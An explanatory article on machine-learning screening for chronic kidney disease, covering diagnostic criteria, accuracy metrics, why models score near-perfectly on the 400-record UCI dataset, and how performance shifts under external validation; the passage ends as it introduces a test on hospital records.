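# Machine-learning screening for chronic kidney disease: from benchmark accuracy to safe clinical use

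## How chronic kidney disease is found and where a classifier would fit

Chronic kidney disease (CKD) is lasting damage to the kidneys or loss of their ability to filter the blood. Most people have no symptoms until it is far advanced. Two cheap tests, one of blood and one of urine, can detect it, but doctors still miss a large share of cases. In response, researchers have built well over a hundred screening classifiers, which are machine-learning models that use a patient's data to estimate the probability that the person has CKD or will develop it. Many of these models score almost perfectly on past patient data, but very few have a track record in clinics. Whether a classifier could help patients depends first on how doctors find the disease without one.

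### What counts as CKD

Chronic kidney disease (CKD) is abnormal kidney structure or function that has lasted at least three months and has implications for health, according to the standard definition from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO, 2024), an international body that writes kidney guidelines. Doctors judge function mainly by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the kidneys' filtering capacity as calculated from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. An eGFR below 60 milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size, counts as reduced. The usual sign of damage is protein leaking into the urine, which doctors measure with the albumin-to-creatinine ratio (ACR). An ACR of 30 milligrams per gram or more is raised. Van de Putte and Speeckaert (2026), in *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis*, list other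 qualifying markers, including persistent blood in the urine and abnormal scans or biopsies.

Either a low eGFR or a marker of kidney damage, such as a high ACR, is enough for a diagnosis of CKD if it lasts three months. A person with an eGFR of 95 and an ACR of 200 for three months has CKD, while a person with an eGFR of 70, normal urine and no other marker does not. The KDIGO criteria then stage the disease by cause, five bands of eGFR and three bands of ACR.

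The urine test matters because a doctor who looked only at eGFR would have missed more than half of all CKD cases in 2017. *Chronic kidney disease*, a review in *The Lancet* by Herrington, Judge and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that 9.1% of the world's population had CKD that year, and that 5.0% of the population had CKD with an eGFR of 60 or higher.

A single low eGFR cannot establish CKD, because the diagnosis requires an abnormality that has lasted at least three months. The low value may come from acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of function that can clear up within days or weeks. In its practice points, KDIGO (2024) warns doctors against inferring chronic disease from one abnormal result. Doctors can establish the duration from earlier blood or urine results, scans showing shrunken kidneys, scarring in a biopsy, a consistent medical history, or repeat tests within and beyond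 the three-month point.

The measurements also vary for reasons unrelated to the kidneys. Creatinine depends on muscle mass, so eGFR can be misleading for a bodybuilder or an amputee. Exercise, menstruation and urinary infection can raise the ACR, and KDIGO recommends confirming a high ACR from a random sample with a first-morning urine sample. But patients may not see the point of a repeat visit if they have not started treatment, so KDIGO allows doctors to begin treatment at the first abnormal result when other signs make CKD likely.

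The diagnostic criteria for CKD matter for the label, the answer that developers train a model to reproduce. If developers label every record with one eGFR below 60 as CKD, the model will learn to classify some temporary kidney injuries as chronic. If they leave out urine results, they will label many people with the disease as healthy.

### How often it goes unfound

*Up to half of life-threatening kidney disease cases remain undiagnosed* (University of Glasgow, 2026) summarizes a three-paper series on CKD, published in *The Lancet* in June 2026 by an international team under the university's Jennifer Lees. About 844 million adults have CKD, and an estimated 30–50% of cases in high-income countries are undiagnosed. The share is probably much higher elsewhere. Women and non-white people may be up to twice as likely as white men to remain undiagnosed.

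Herrington and colleagues trace the 844 million figure, which was in use by about 2017, to population samples from 32 countries. The Global Burden of Disease collaborators give a more recent estimate in *Global, regional, and national burden of chronic kidney disease in adults, 1990–2023*. *Development of a Low-Cost Portable Exhaled Breath Ammonia Detector* reports their totals as about 788 million adults in 2023 and 378 million in 1990. The 844 million and 788 million totals come from different methods, so the lower one does not indicate a decline.

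Studies of people at known risk find many undiagnosed cases. *Chronic kidney disease in high-risk populations* (de Sa, 2026) discusses a Brazilian study of more than 14,000 adults with diabetes or high blood pressure who did not know of any kidney disease, nearly one in five of whom met the KDIGO criteria. Warning signs also differ by place. *Wits kidney disease expert brings African perspective to landmark Lancet papers* (Wits University, 2026) reports that diabetes dominates in much of the Global North, whereas high blood pressure may be the more important sign in African settings, including in much younger people. A classifier trained on one of these populations might flag the wrong people in the other.

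### Whom to test, and whether it helps

KDIGO advises doctors to test people at risk of CKD using both eGFR and ACR. The risk groups in Herrington and colleagues' review include people over 60 and those with diabetes, high blood pressure, cardiovascular disease, obesity or a family history of CKD. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care* (Tangri, Cheungpasitporn and colleagues, 2025), written for a working group of the American Society of Nephrology, reports that screening rates are low in nearly every country and that testing often relies on eGFR alone.

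The American College of Physicians recommends against screening people without risk factors, according to *Evaluation of a Community-Based Chronic Kidney Disease Screening Program*. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that assesses preventive care, concluded in 2012 that there was too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of routine screening in adults without symptoms (*Screening for Chronic Kidney Disease*, 2014). The panel now marks that statement as out of date on its *Chronic Kidney Disease* page and is reviewing the evidence.

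No randomized trial has shown better outcomes from screening people without symptoms, as Van de Putte and Speeckaert point out. The case for screening is therefore indirect. The disease can progress without symptoms, the tests are cheap, and large trials since 2019 have shown that several drugs slow the loss of kidney function and lower cardiovascular risk. The most prominent are the SGLT2 inhibitors, originally diabetes drugs.

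That argument is reasonable, but the people whom screening finds are often at an earlier stage than those for whom the drug evidence is strongest. Someone with an eGFR of 70, an ACR of 50 and neither diabetes nor heart failure falls outside the SGLT2 recommendations that Herrington and colleagues summarize. Such a person could still benefit from blood pressure treatment or a statin, but the likely gain is smaller and harder to estimate.

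*Delays in screening, diagnosis and monitoring* (Fusco, Weatherall and Hurrell, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and linked delay to worse outcomes and higher costs. This observational evidence does not establish that delay caused either, because people diagnosed late differ from others in many ways besides the delay. Weatherall also works for Boehringer Ingelheim, which sells an SGLT2 inhibitor.

A simulation cited in *Kidney health for all* suggests that population-wide ACR screening followed by treatment could lower the lifetime incidence of dialysis or transplantation by 21.8%. Whether screening the general population is cost-effective has become less settled. Van de Putte and Speeckaert report that it is not, but Brook, Korzeniewski and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Chronic Kidney Disease by Mobile Health Unit Outreach*, point to newer studies in which it could be, now that effective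 preventive drugs exist.

A simulated benefit depends on what people do after an abnormal result. Kaur (2026), in *Kidney disease often goes undetected even though there are simple tests*, reports that a Singapore program had screened 9,065 at-risk people by December 2026. Of these, 14.8% needed further evaluation, and 70% of those had gone for it, which leaves about 400 people with a worrying result and no follow-up. If a classifier's only effect is to send more people for testing, its benefit is uncertain for the same reason.

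### Three tasks that papers call prediction

Much of the literature on CKD models uses "prediction" for three different tasks. The first is detecting disease that is already present, where the patient data and the label come from about the same time. The second is forecasting new disease in people without CKD. The third is forecasting progression, such as kidney failure, in people who already have CKD.

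Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, sorted 169 studies by whether they detected existing disease or forecast a later outcome. They counted a study as forecasting only if it had an identifiable starting point, used data available by then, and measured a later outcome over a definable period. A study did not qualify just by calling its model "predictive" or using a type of neural network meant for sequences. They found that 122 studies dealt with detection and only 46 contained a forecast. The search covered a single bibliographic database, so the exact split could shift, but the imbalance is too large to be an accident of the search. None of the studies on public benchmark data made a forecast. These include studies using the UCI dataset, a set of 400 Indian patient records on which many developers train and test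 CKD classifiers.

How useful a good score is depends on whether the model detects existing disease or forecasts it. Detection from creatinine and ACR repeats a calculation that any laboratory can do, so a detection model is useful only where those tests are missing or nobody has acted on them. A forecasting model must correctly predict what no test can yet show. Van de Putte and Speeckaert describe one example, in which Yoshizaki and colleagues followed over 30,000 people for six years to predict who would reach an eGFR below 60 or develop protein in the urine.

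### Possible jobs for a classifier

One use for a classifier is choosing whom to test. It would score people using data a clinic already holds, such as age, blood pressure, diagnoses and prescriptions, and those with high scores would get the blood and urine tests. The alternative is the guideline's list of risk groups, which needs no machine learning. A model that mostly picks out older people with diabetes adds little to that list. It could add more by finding people the list misses, or by ranking the people on it when a clinic cannot test them all.

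Some tools would move testing out of the clinic. Tangri and colleagues describe home kits in which a smartphone reads a urine dipstick, and devices that identify CKD from an image of the retina without laboratory work.

A classifier could also search existing records for undiagnosed cases. Some patients have two low eGFR values more than three months apart and no diagnosis on file. A simple search rule will find them, and a classifier has to beat that rule to justify its complexity. Records with only one abnormal value, or with no urine test, are harder to judge. For these patients, a classifier's probability might help a doctor decide whom to call back first, though the diagnosis would still depend on the repeat test.

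A model can also rank patients who already have a diagnosis, which is the most established use. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation (KFRE) estimates the risk of kidney failure over two or five years from age, sex, eGFR and ACR. Herrington and colleagues recommend referral to a specialist when the five-year risk exceeds 3–5%. Newer models are designed for earlier stages of the disease. Klinrisk, for instance, uses routine blood results and the ACR, and Tangri and colleagues report that its developers validated it in more than 5.8 million people.

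### How to read an accuracy figure

Developers fit a model to one group of records, the training set, and then test it on records they have held back, the test set. They keep the two separate because a flexible model can memorize quirks of its training records and then do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting.

Suppose a clinic runs a finished classifier on 1,000 adults, of whom 100 have CKD. These figures are invented, but the 10% prevalence is close to the 2017 global estimate.

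| | Has CKD | Does not have CKD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the person | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag the person | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here only 80 of 170, or 47%. Accuracy, the share of all people classified correctly, is 89%, which is lower than the 90% that a useless model would reach by never flagging anyone.

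Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. In a high-risk group where 200 of 1,000 people have CKD, about the rate in the Brazilian study, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 160 people correctly and 80 wrongly, so the value rises to 67%. It reaches 89% in a research dataset where half the records are cases. Among 1,000 younger adults with only 20 cases, it drops to 14%, or about six false alarms for every case found.

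Most papers lead with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The table gives 100 × 900, or 90,000, such pairs. If the flag were the model's only output, the model would order 64,800 pairs correctly (80 × 810) and 1,800 wrongly (20 × 90), and tie on the other 23,400. Ties count as half, so the AUROC would be 0.85.

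That figure would be the same in all four populations above, although the positive predictive value ranges from 14% to 89%. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. It does not measure calibration, meaning whether, for example, 20 in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease.

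## Why models score almost perfectly on the standard dataset

Sixty of the 169 studies that Suleiman and colleagues reviewed used the UCI dataset or a direct copy of it, and accuracies near 100% are common among them. There are three likely explanations. Developers may have let information from the test records reach the model during training. The predictors may already reveal the diagnosis. Or the dataset may compare very ill people with healthy ones, two groups that almost any method can tell apart. A 2026 re-analysis of the dataset quantifies the first two effects and gives indirect evidence on the third.

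### What the 400 records contain

Rubini, Soundarapandian and Eswaran (2015) donated the dataset, *Chronic Kidney Disease*, to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive. Each of its 400 rows holds one patient's label and values for 24 predictors. Eleven predictors are numbers, such as age, blood pressure, creatinine and hemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells). The other 13 are categories, including graded urine findings, diagnoses such as diabetes, and signs of illness such as poor appetite and swollen feet. The dataset has 250 patients labeled "ckd" and 150 labeled "notckd", so a model that labeled every patient "ckd" would be right 62.5% of the time.

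The donors' page gives the source only as "the hospital" and the collection period as nearly two months. It gives no city or country, and later authors have supplied the location themselves. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) lists the data as Indian. *Chronic kidney disease dataset*, a university teaching page by Brett, places the hospital in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and adds that it is "maybe" Apollo Reach in Karaikudi. The data probably come from India, but the name of the hospital is a guess.

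Other gaps matter more for interpreting a score. The page does not explain how the hospital chose the patients, who assigned the labels or by what criteria. The 24 predictors do not include sex, so nobody can calculate an eGFR from the creatinine values. Urine albumin appears as a grade from 0 to 5 instead of an ACR. Each patient has only one set of measurements, with no dates, so nobody can check whether an abnormality lasted three months. The data are therefore not enough to establish whether the 250 cases meet the KDIGO criteria and the 150 others do not, or whether a given test came before or after the diagnosis.

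### Near-perfect scores on records the model had not seen

Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, tried to reproduce a 2023 paper by Islam and colleagues that reported accuracies of about 98.3% and 99.2% on the UCI dataset with XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many small decision trees. They repaired one row whose values had shifted a column to the right, then set aside 120 records as a test set and kept 280 for development.

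They built 81 pipelines, each a full chain of steps from raw record to prediction. Each pipeline combined one of three ways of handling missing values, one of three ways of presenting the predictors and one of nine algorithms. They compared the pipelines by cross-validation on the 280 development records. They divided the records into five parts, trained on four, scored the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been held back once. Doing this three times with different divisions gave 15 scores per pipeline. They used those scores to choose a few pipelines, and ran only these on the 120 test records.

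Scores remained high in one pipeline that picked eight of the predictors and fed them to Extra Trees, a method that averages many randomized decision trees. Extra Trees averaged 98.7% in cross-validation and classified 118 of the 120 test records correctly, while XGBoost classified all 120 correctly. The test set was not entirely new to the researchers, who had used all 400 records in an earlier version of the analysis, but they report that they chose no settings by comparing test results.

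Overfitting would produce poor results on new records, but Yang and Zhao's models did well on new records as long as those came from the same 400. This weakens a common explanation for the high scores. Hossain and colleagues treat the scores on this dataset as evidence of overfitting, and Van de Putte and Speeckaert call near-perfect scores without safeguards a marker of probable overfitting. The scores must instead come from something that the training and test records share.

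### Did information leak in during preparation?

Data leakage occurs when a model receives information during development that it would not have in real use. The kind that critics of small studies raise most often comes from preparing the data in the wrong order. For example, if a developer fills in missing hemoglobin values with the median of all 400 patients before splitting off the test set, the filled-in training values depend partly on the test patients. Leakage also occurs if the developer rescales values using all the records or selects predictors using all the labels. Selecting predictors this way is potentially the most serious of these errors, because the test patients' labels then influence which predictors the model uses.

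Yang and Zhao measured the effect of leakage from the preparation steps by running cross-validation in two ways. In the correct version, they refitted every preparation step inside each training portion. In the leaky version, they fitted the steps once on all the development records before cross-validation. The 54 pipelines that kept every record averaged 97.48% accuracy in the correct version and 97.52% in the leaky one. The change for individual pipelines ranged from a loss of 0.9 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. When they repeated the comparison on all 400 records, the leaky version scored slightly lower on average, 97.9% against 98.1%.

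The effect was small because the median of 280 values hardly changes when 56 of them are left out, and there were only 24 predictors to choose from. In a study that selected a few genes from thousands, the same mistake could produce a high score from pure noise. Yang and Zhao also did not test every mistake of this type. Some developers balance the two groups by creating synthetic patients, often by interpolating between real ones. If they do this before splitting the data, near-copies of test patients can end up in the training set. The re-analysis therefore cannot rule out that leakage inflated scores in some papers that used the dataset, but it does show that models can score almost perfectly on these records without it.

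### Do the predictors contain the answer?

The second explanation is circularity, meaning that the predictors overlap with whatever determined the label. The 24 predictors include creatinine and urine albumin, which help define CKD.

Yang and Zhao tested this by grouping the predictors by their clinical relation to the disease, removing groups, and repeating the cross-validation with Extra Trees. Creatinine and urea, waste products that the kidneys clear, were the markers of kidney function. Six urine findings were markers of damage. Five blood-count fields, including hemoglobin and a diagnosis of anemia, mostly reflect the consequences of established disease, because failing kidneys produce less of the hormone that stimulates red blood cells. The table gives their rounded results.

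| Predictors available to the model | Number | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 99% | 1.00 |
| All except creatinine and urea | 22 | 99% | 1.00 |
| All except the blood-count fields | 19 | 99% | 1.00 |
| All except the urine findings | 18 | 96% | 1.00 |
| All except creatinine, urea and the urine findings | 16 | 96% | 0.99 |
| All except creatinine, urea, the urine findings and the blood-count fields | 11 | 89% | 0.98 |
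| Only creatinine and urine albumin | 2 | 88% | 0.95 |
| Only creatinine and urea | 2 | 84% | 0.94 |
| Only age, blood pressure, sugar in blood and urine, and diagnoses of high blood pressure, diabetes and heart disease | 7 | 84% | 0.96 |

Removing creatinine and urea lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the ordinary variation between cross-validation rounds. Circularity still plays a part, because several groups of predictors describe the same failing kidneys, and a model that loses one group can recover most of the information from the others. In the later rows, only removing all three groups together raised errors from about 1 in 100 to 11 in 100.

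The two-predictor rows are evidence against the simplest form of circularity, in which the hospital labeled patients by a cutoff on creatinine and albumin. If it had, a model with just those two fields should have come close to a perfect score, but it reached 88%. Missing values and the coarse albumin grade could account for some of the shortfall. More likely, whoever assigned the labels knew the whole chart, including the anemia, the swelling and the patient's history. In that case the 24 predictors nearly duplicate what the doctor saw, and a model that reproduces the doctor's label from them has not discovered anything.

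Hossain and colleagues propose names for these overlaps. Direct leakage means using a predictor that is part of the diagnostic criteria, such as eGFR, creatinine or urine albumin. Proxy leakage means using one that is nearly redundant with those criteria, such as urea. Temporal leakage means using information recorded after the outcome, such as a dialysis code. The researchers also tested four algorithms, whose accuracy was 92.5–97.5% without the suspect predictors, 97.5% for all four with proxies added, and 98.75–100% with the diagnostic predictors. These figures are all multiples of 1.25 points, as they would be with a test set of 80 records, a fifth of the UCI dataset. If so, the largest gain is six more patients classified correctly and the smallest is one.

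Hossain and colleagues also compared 19 published studies and found that those with high leakage scores averaged 95.5% accuracy, while those free of leakage averaged 80.2%. They attribute the difference to leakage, but they also list eight studies that used the UCI dataset, on which models score highly even after the suspect predictors are removed, so the gap reflects both leakage and easy data.

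Their scoring also penalizes any use of creatinine, even where the study measured it at the start and the outcome came later. That is too strict, because creatinine today is a legitimate predictor of kidney disease in five years, and a doctor would have the result when making the forecast. Using creatinine is circular only when the label describes the patient's condition at the time of the measurement.

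### Very ill people against healthy people

The model still had an AUROC of 0.98 without any of the 13 kidney, urine and blood-count fields, and 0.96 with only seven ordinary risk factors. Circularity cannot easily explain these scores, because age, diabetes and high blood pressure do not define CKD. The remaining explanation is the choice of patients. If the 250 cases mostly had advanced disease and the 150 others were mostly healthy, the two groups would differ in nearly every way.

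A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a test detects every severe case of CKD but only 60% of mild ones, and that it never flags healthy people but does flag 25% of older people who have diabetes without kidney disease. It would classify everyone correctly in a sample of 250 severe cases and 150 healthy people. Suppose a clinic then uses the same test on 1,000 older patients with diabetes, of whom 20 have severe CKD, 180 have mild CKD and 800 have none. It would find 128 of the 200 cases and wrongly flag 200 people, so its accuracy would be 73% and most of its flags would be false.

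No one has shown directly that the UCI dataset is a sample of this kind, because the file doesn't give the cases' disease stage or explain how the hospital chose the comparison patients. The indirect evidence is fairly strong, though. Yang and Zhao found that most of the predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which means that few patients were borderline for their models. They also used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the predictors, and found that a diagnosis of high blood pressure had the largest share, narrowly ahead of urine albumin. That diagnosis would not help much in the Brazilian study of high-risk adults, all of whom had high blood pressure or diabetes.

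Another group's result on the same 400 records supports this conclusion. Van de Putte and Speeckaert report that Metherall and colleagues restricted a model to measurements that people can take at home and still reached 92.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.965. Adding laboratory values raised accuracy above 99%. Van de Putte and Speeckaert rightly suspect the higher accuracy because creatinine helps to define the label, but the result from home measurements is remarkable too. Both explanations apply here, since the patients are easy to separate without laboratory tests and those tests remove most of the remaining errors.

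Records labelled CKD also have far more missing values than the others, which gives models a signal unrelated to the patients' bodies.

### Picking a winner among equals

Papers on the UCI dataset usually compare several algorithms and name the best, but the data are so easy to classify that the choice is close to arbitrary. Eight of Yang and Zhao's 81 pipelines tied for first place with perfect cross-validation scores. All eight discarded every record with a missing value, which left only 112 development records, most of them from people without CKD. Among the 54 pipelines that kept every record, the best pipelines for the three ways of presenting the predictors scored 98.7%, 99.1% and 99.4%. The differences between these scores were smaller than the variation in each pipeline's score from one cross-validation round to the next.

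A further analysis measured how much picking the best pipeline inflates its score. The full comparison of 54 pipelines was repeated inside each of the 15 training portions, and only the winner was scored on the records held back. Nine different pipelines won at least once, and the winner of the main analysis won twice. The winners averaged 99.4% in the comparisons that selected them and 98.5% on the records held back, so choosing the best of 54 added about one percentage point.

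Selection inflates the reported score more when a developer chooses a pipeline by its test-set results. If Yang and Zhao had scored all 54 pipelines on the 120 test records, eight would have scored 100%, and they could have reported that as their result. Some of the perfect scores in the literature may have arisen this way, although it is hard to confirm for any particular paper.

A test set of 120 records is also too small to separate good models from slightly better ones. Yang and Zhao report an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of 94.1% to 99.8% for 118 correct out of 120. The result is therefore compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1 in 17 to 1 in 500.

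A perfect score also has a confidence interval. When a model makes no errors in *n* records, the lower limit is 0.025 raised to the power 1/*n*. XGBoost classified all 120 records correctly, so its lower limit is 97.0%. One of the pipelines that discarded incomplete records classified 46 out of 46 records correctly, and its lower limit is 92.3%, below that of the model that made two mistakes in 120.

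The paper that Yang and Zhao reproduced reported that accuracy rose from about 98.3% to 99.2% after a step it described as principal component analysis, which condenses many predictors into fewer combined ones. In a test set of 120 patients, that is one more correct answer, 119 instead of 118. Yang and Zhao found that the step improved XGBoost by 1.6 points in cross-validation. But it gave the best pipelines that kept every record an advantage of only 0.4 points. They also tried four random splits, and the pipeline that was most accurate on the test records used the step in only one of them.

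All these intervals apply only to further records from the same source. At a different hospital, the accuracy could fall well below the lower limit.

### A circular model can pass a test elsewhere

Testing a finished model on patients from another place, time or health system, known as external validation, does not reliably expose circularity. It is the usual way to check doubtful scores, and it works well for many other problems.

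Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning model based on routine metabolic laboratory indices*, built a model from routine blood tests, urine findings and clinical details. All their patients already had CKD and were under specialist care. The task was to separate patients with an eGFR below 60 (stages G3a to G5) from those in stages G1 and G2. The best of five algorithms appears to generalise well, with an AUROC of 0.972 on held-back patients from the same hospital and 0.965 on patients from another hospital and a clinic.

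The study derived its label from eGFR, so it left the inputs to eGFR (creatinine, age and sex) out of the model. Other predictors still carried information about the label. Urea, by far the most influential predictor, builds up in the blood as filtration falls, much as creatinine does. Its average level was almost three times as high in the advanced group as in the other.

The second most influential predictor was the type of kidney disease. Ye and colleagues included it to capture the cause of each patient's illness, but one of its categories, "chronic renal failure", describes how much kidney function a patient has lost rather than why. That category covered 183 of the 196 patients in the advanced group and 29 of the 84 in the other. A rule that calls a patient advanced whenever the chart lists chronic renal failure would classify 238 of the 280 correctly, or 85%. The model's accuracy on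 held-out patients from that hospital was 88%.

The model's strong performance at other sites is not surprising. Urea rises as filtration falls in patients everywhere. Doctors in affiliated hospitals are likely to use "chronic renal failure" in similar ways, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some specialist teams may have overlapped between the sites. External validation tests whether the link between predictors and label holds in new patients. When the predictors almost define the label, the link will hold, and a high score is little evidence that the model is useful.

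The second test was also small. The paper reports 52 external patients, but its tables account for only 48, and the reported sensitivity and specificity imply that 36 had advanced disease and 12 did not. The AUROC of 0.965 therefore comes from 432 pairs of patients, each including one of the same 12 people without advanced disease.

Ye and colleagues intend the model for specialist clinics, not for screening, and argue that it complements eGFR by capturing a wider metabolic picture. Their study cannot show whether it does, because they scored the model only on how well it reproduced the eGFR category. They also included only patients with a same-day creatinine result, so a laboratory could have calculated that category directly for everyone in the study.

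A more informative test would compare the model with the calculation it reproduces, or try it on patients for whom that calculation is unavailable or unreliable, such as people with very little muscle. The reference standard would then have to be something other than creatinine, such as directly measured kidney filtration.

### How reviewers rate the evidence

Both of the large 2026 reviews used *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a structured checklist that updates a 2019 tool, to assess the literature. It has separate parts for how researchers developed a model and how they evaluated it. In each part, reviewers answer questions about the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, then rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. They also judge how well the participants, predictors and outcome match the intended use. A high risk of bias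 means that a reported score may differ systematically from the model's real performance, but it does not establish that the score is wrong, or by how much.

| | Suleiman and colleagues | Van de Putte and Speeckaert |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 169 | 57 |
| Search | Scopus, 2021 to August 2026, English only | PubMed, Embase and Web of Science, 2016 to April 2025, any language |
| High risk of bias | 156 for development, 164 for evaluation | 49 |
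| Unclear | 13 for development, 5 for evaluation | 1 |
| Low | 0 | 7 |

Suleiman and colleagues found the most problems in the analysis, where they rated 159 of the 169 evaluations at high risk for reasons that included small datasets, incomplete reporting and poor separation between the data used to build a model and the data used to test it. They rated the predictors as unclear in 168 studies because the papers did not properly explain when the measurements were taken or the order of the steps used to prepare the data. Readers therefore cannot rule out leakage in most of this literature, even where none occurred.

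The same review found that 127 studies reported accuracy and only 12 assessed calibration. Nearly all of those 12 were forecasting studies. That fits the pattern on the UCI dataset, where the two groups are so different that intermediate probabilities are of little use in telling them apart.

Van de Putte and Speeckaert found similar faults, including feature selection outside the cross-validation rounds, crude handling of missing data, and outcomes that did not follow the KDIGO criteria, particularly in models trained on the UCI dataset. They found that several studies were circular because the outcome was calculated from variables that also served as predictors.

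Both reviews have weaknesses. Van de Putte and Speeckaert wrote a narrative review without a registered protocol. They chose 57 papers from 210 full texts by relevance to their question, and did the selection and rating themselves. They also included studies of scans, biopsies and retinal photographs, so not all of the 49 used tables of laboratory values. Suleiman and colleagues had a stronger design, in which two people screened the papers independently and two reviewed the ratings. But they rated none of 169 studies as low risk, so their ratings don't help a reader tell the better ones apart. Their review also covers a more recent period and includes many papers on the UCI dataset, which may partly explain why they found no low-risk studies and the other team found seven. The two teams may also have applied the same checklist differently.

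The two teams also disagree about what a near-perfect score means. Van de Putte and Speeckaert call it biologically implausible in a disease as varied as CKD. Suleiman and colleagues decline to infer bias from the score alone and treat it as a benchmark result whose relevance to other data is unknown. Yang and Zhao's re-analysis supports the second view for this dataset, because scores stayed high after they removed the analytical errors they tested for. That left the choice of patients and predictors, which changing the algorithm cannot correct.

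For the same reason, the number of papers adds little to the evidence. Sixty studies of the same 400 people test different methods on one group of patients from one source. Even a new study of the dataset that followed every rule of analysis would lack information on how the hospital selected the patients or defined the disease, the first and third areas on the checklist.

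## What happens when a model is moved to other patients

Running the finished model, unchanged, on new patients is the only direct way to find out whether its score holds beyond the original records. How informative this test is depends on how much the new patients differ from the original ones.

### Four kinds of test

Yang and Zhao's 120 test records came from a random split of the original data. Because they come from the same hospital and laboratory as the training records and have roughly the same mix of illness, testing on them can reveal overfitting but little else.

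Temporal validation uses patients from a later period, usually at the same hospital. It can expose drift, for example after the laboratory buys a new analyzer or doctors begin to refer people earlier. Geographic or institutional validation moves the model to another region or hospital, where testing and record-keeping practices also differ. The hardest test uses an independent cohort, which other researchers recruited under their own entry rules for another purpose, such as a population survey or a drug trial.

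Suleiman and colleagues could not identify a held-out split or any external test in 136 of the 169 studies they reviewed. Of the rest, 12 used a held-out split, 17 tested the model at another site and 4 used an independent cohort. None tested a model on patients from a later period than its training data, although those are the only patients a clinic would use it on. External tests were much more common in the forecasting studies, with 16 of 46 reporting one, against 5 of the other 123. Suleiman and colleagues also warn that pooling patients from many hospitals is not external validation if every hospital contributed to the training.

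### What changes from place to place

Patients can differ a good deal even between two provinces of one country. Ferguson, Ravani and colleagues (2022) trained Klinrisk, the progression model that estimates who will lose kidney function, on residents of Manitoba in Canada and tested it in Alberta (*Development and External Validation of a Machine Learning Model*). The Manitoba residents had more protein in their urine, and more of them had high blood pressure (70%, against 51% in Alberta). Over five years, 7.8% of the Manitoba training group and 5.1% of the Alberta group reached the outcome that the model predicts, a confirmed 40% fall in eGFR or kidney failure.

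These are differences in case mix, and they affect AUROC as well as the number of cases. AUROC falls in a group without very healthy and very ill people, even though the model works exactly as before.

Laboratories also differ in methods and units. Canadian laboratories report the ACR in milligrams per millimole and American ones in milligrams per gram, so a raised value starts at about 3.4 in Canada and 30 in the United States. The UCI dataset gives white-cell counts per cubic millimeter, such as 7,800, where an American hospital would usually write 7.8. Some laboratories report urea and others only the nitrogen in it, which weighs a little under half as much. A person reading a chart adjusts for these differences automatically, but a model trained on the UCI data would treat 7.8 as a far lower count than 7,800 unless the units are converted first.

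Coding practices affect both the predictors and the outcome. Ferguson and colleagues counted someone as being on long-term dialysis after two billing claims in Manitoba, but after one entry in a registry of dialysis and transplant patients in Alberta. The definition of the outcome can also change. Their study counted an eGFR below 10 as kidney failure, while a later test of the same model in drug-trial participants used a cutoff of 15, which people reach sooner.

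### The same flag where the disease is rarer

A change in prevalence has the most predictable effect. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In the UCI dataset, where 250 of the 400 people (62.5%) are labelled as having CKD, it would flag 225 of those 250 and 15 of the other 150, so its positive predictive value would be 94%. Among 400 patients at a hypothetical clinic where 10% have CKD, it would flag 36 of the 40 with the disease and 36 of the 360 without it, so its positive predictive value would drop to 50%.

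The drop occurs because the clinic's patients were much less likely to have the disease before they were flagged. In both places, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 0.90 / 0.10, or 9. The odds start at 5 to 3 in the dataset and end at 15 to 1, while in the clinic they start at 1 to 9 and end at 1 to 1.

In a real example, Ferguson and colleagues looked at the tenth of people with the highest predicted risk in each province and counted how many reached the outcome within two years.

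| | Manitoba | Alberta |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 58% | 65% |
| Specificity | 92% | 91% |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 11% |

In both provinces, a flag multiplied the odds of progression by about seven. The figures imply that about 4% of people in Manitoba progressed within two years, compared with under 2% in Alberta. That gap accounts for nearly all of the difference in the bottom row. Almost nine in ten flagged patients in Alberta would go two years without progressing, even though the model had lost none of its ability to rank people by risk.

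Sensitivity and specificity held steady here because the two populations were broadly similar. They can also fall in patients with milder disease, which would lower the 50% in the clinic example further.

### Five perfect models on 97 hospital patients

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, moved models trained on the UCI dataset to an American hospital. The five models used common methods: logistic regression (which adds up weighted predictors), random forest, XGBoost, a support vector machine (which finds the boundary that best separates two groups) and naive Bayes (which treats each predictor as a separate piece of evidence). Eniolade trained them on 279 UCI records, used 60 more to adjust the probabilities and tested them on the remaining 61, where all five had an AUROC of 1.00.

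The new patients came from the public demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, a database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The demonstration version holds 100 patients and is intended for practicing code. Eniolade kept the 97 with a creatinine result from their first admission and labeled the 23 with an eGFR below 60 as having CKD. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test and says it does not estimate performance in any real clinic.

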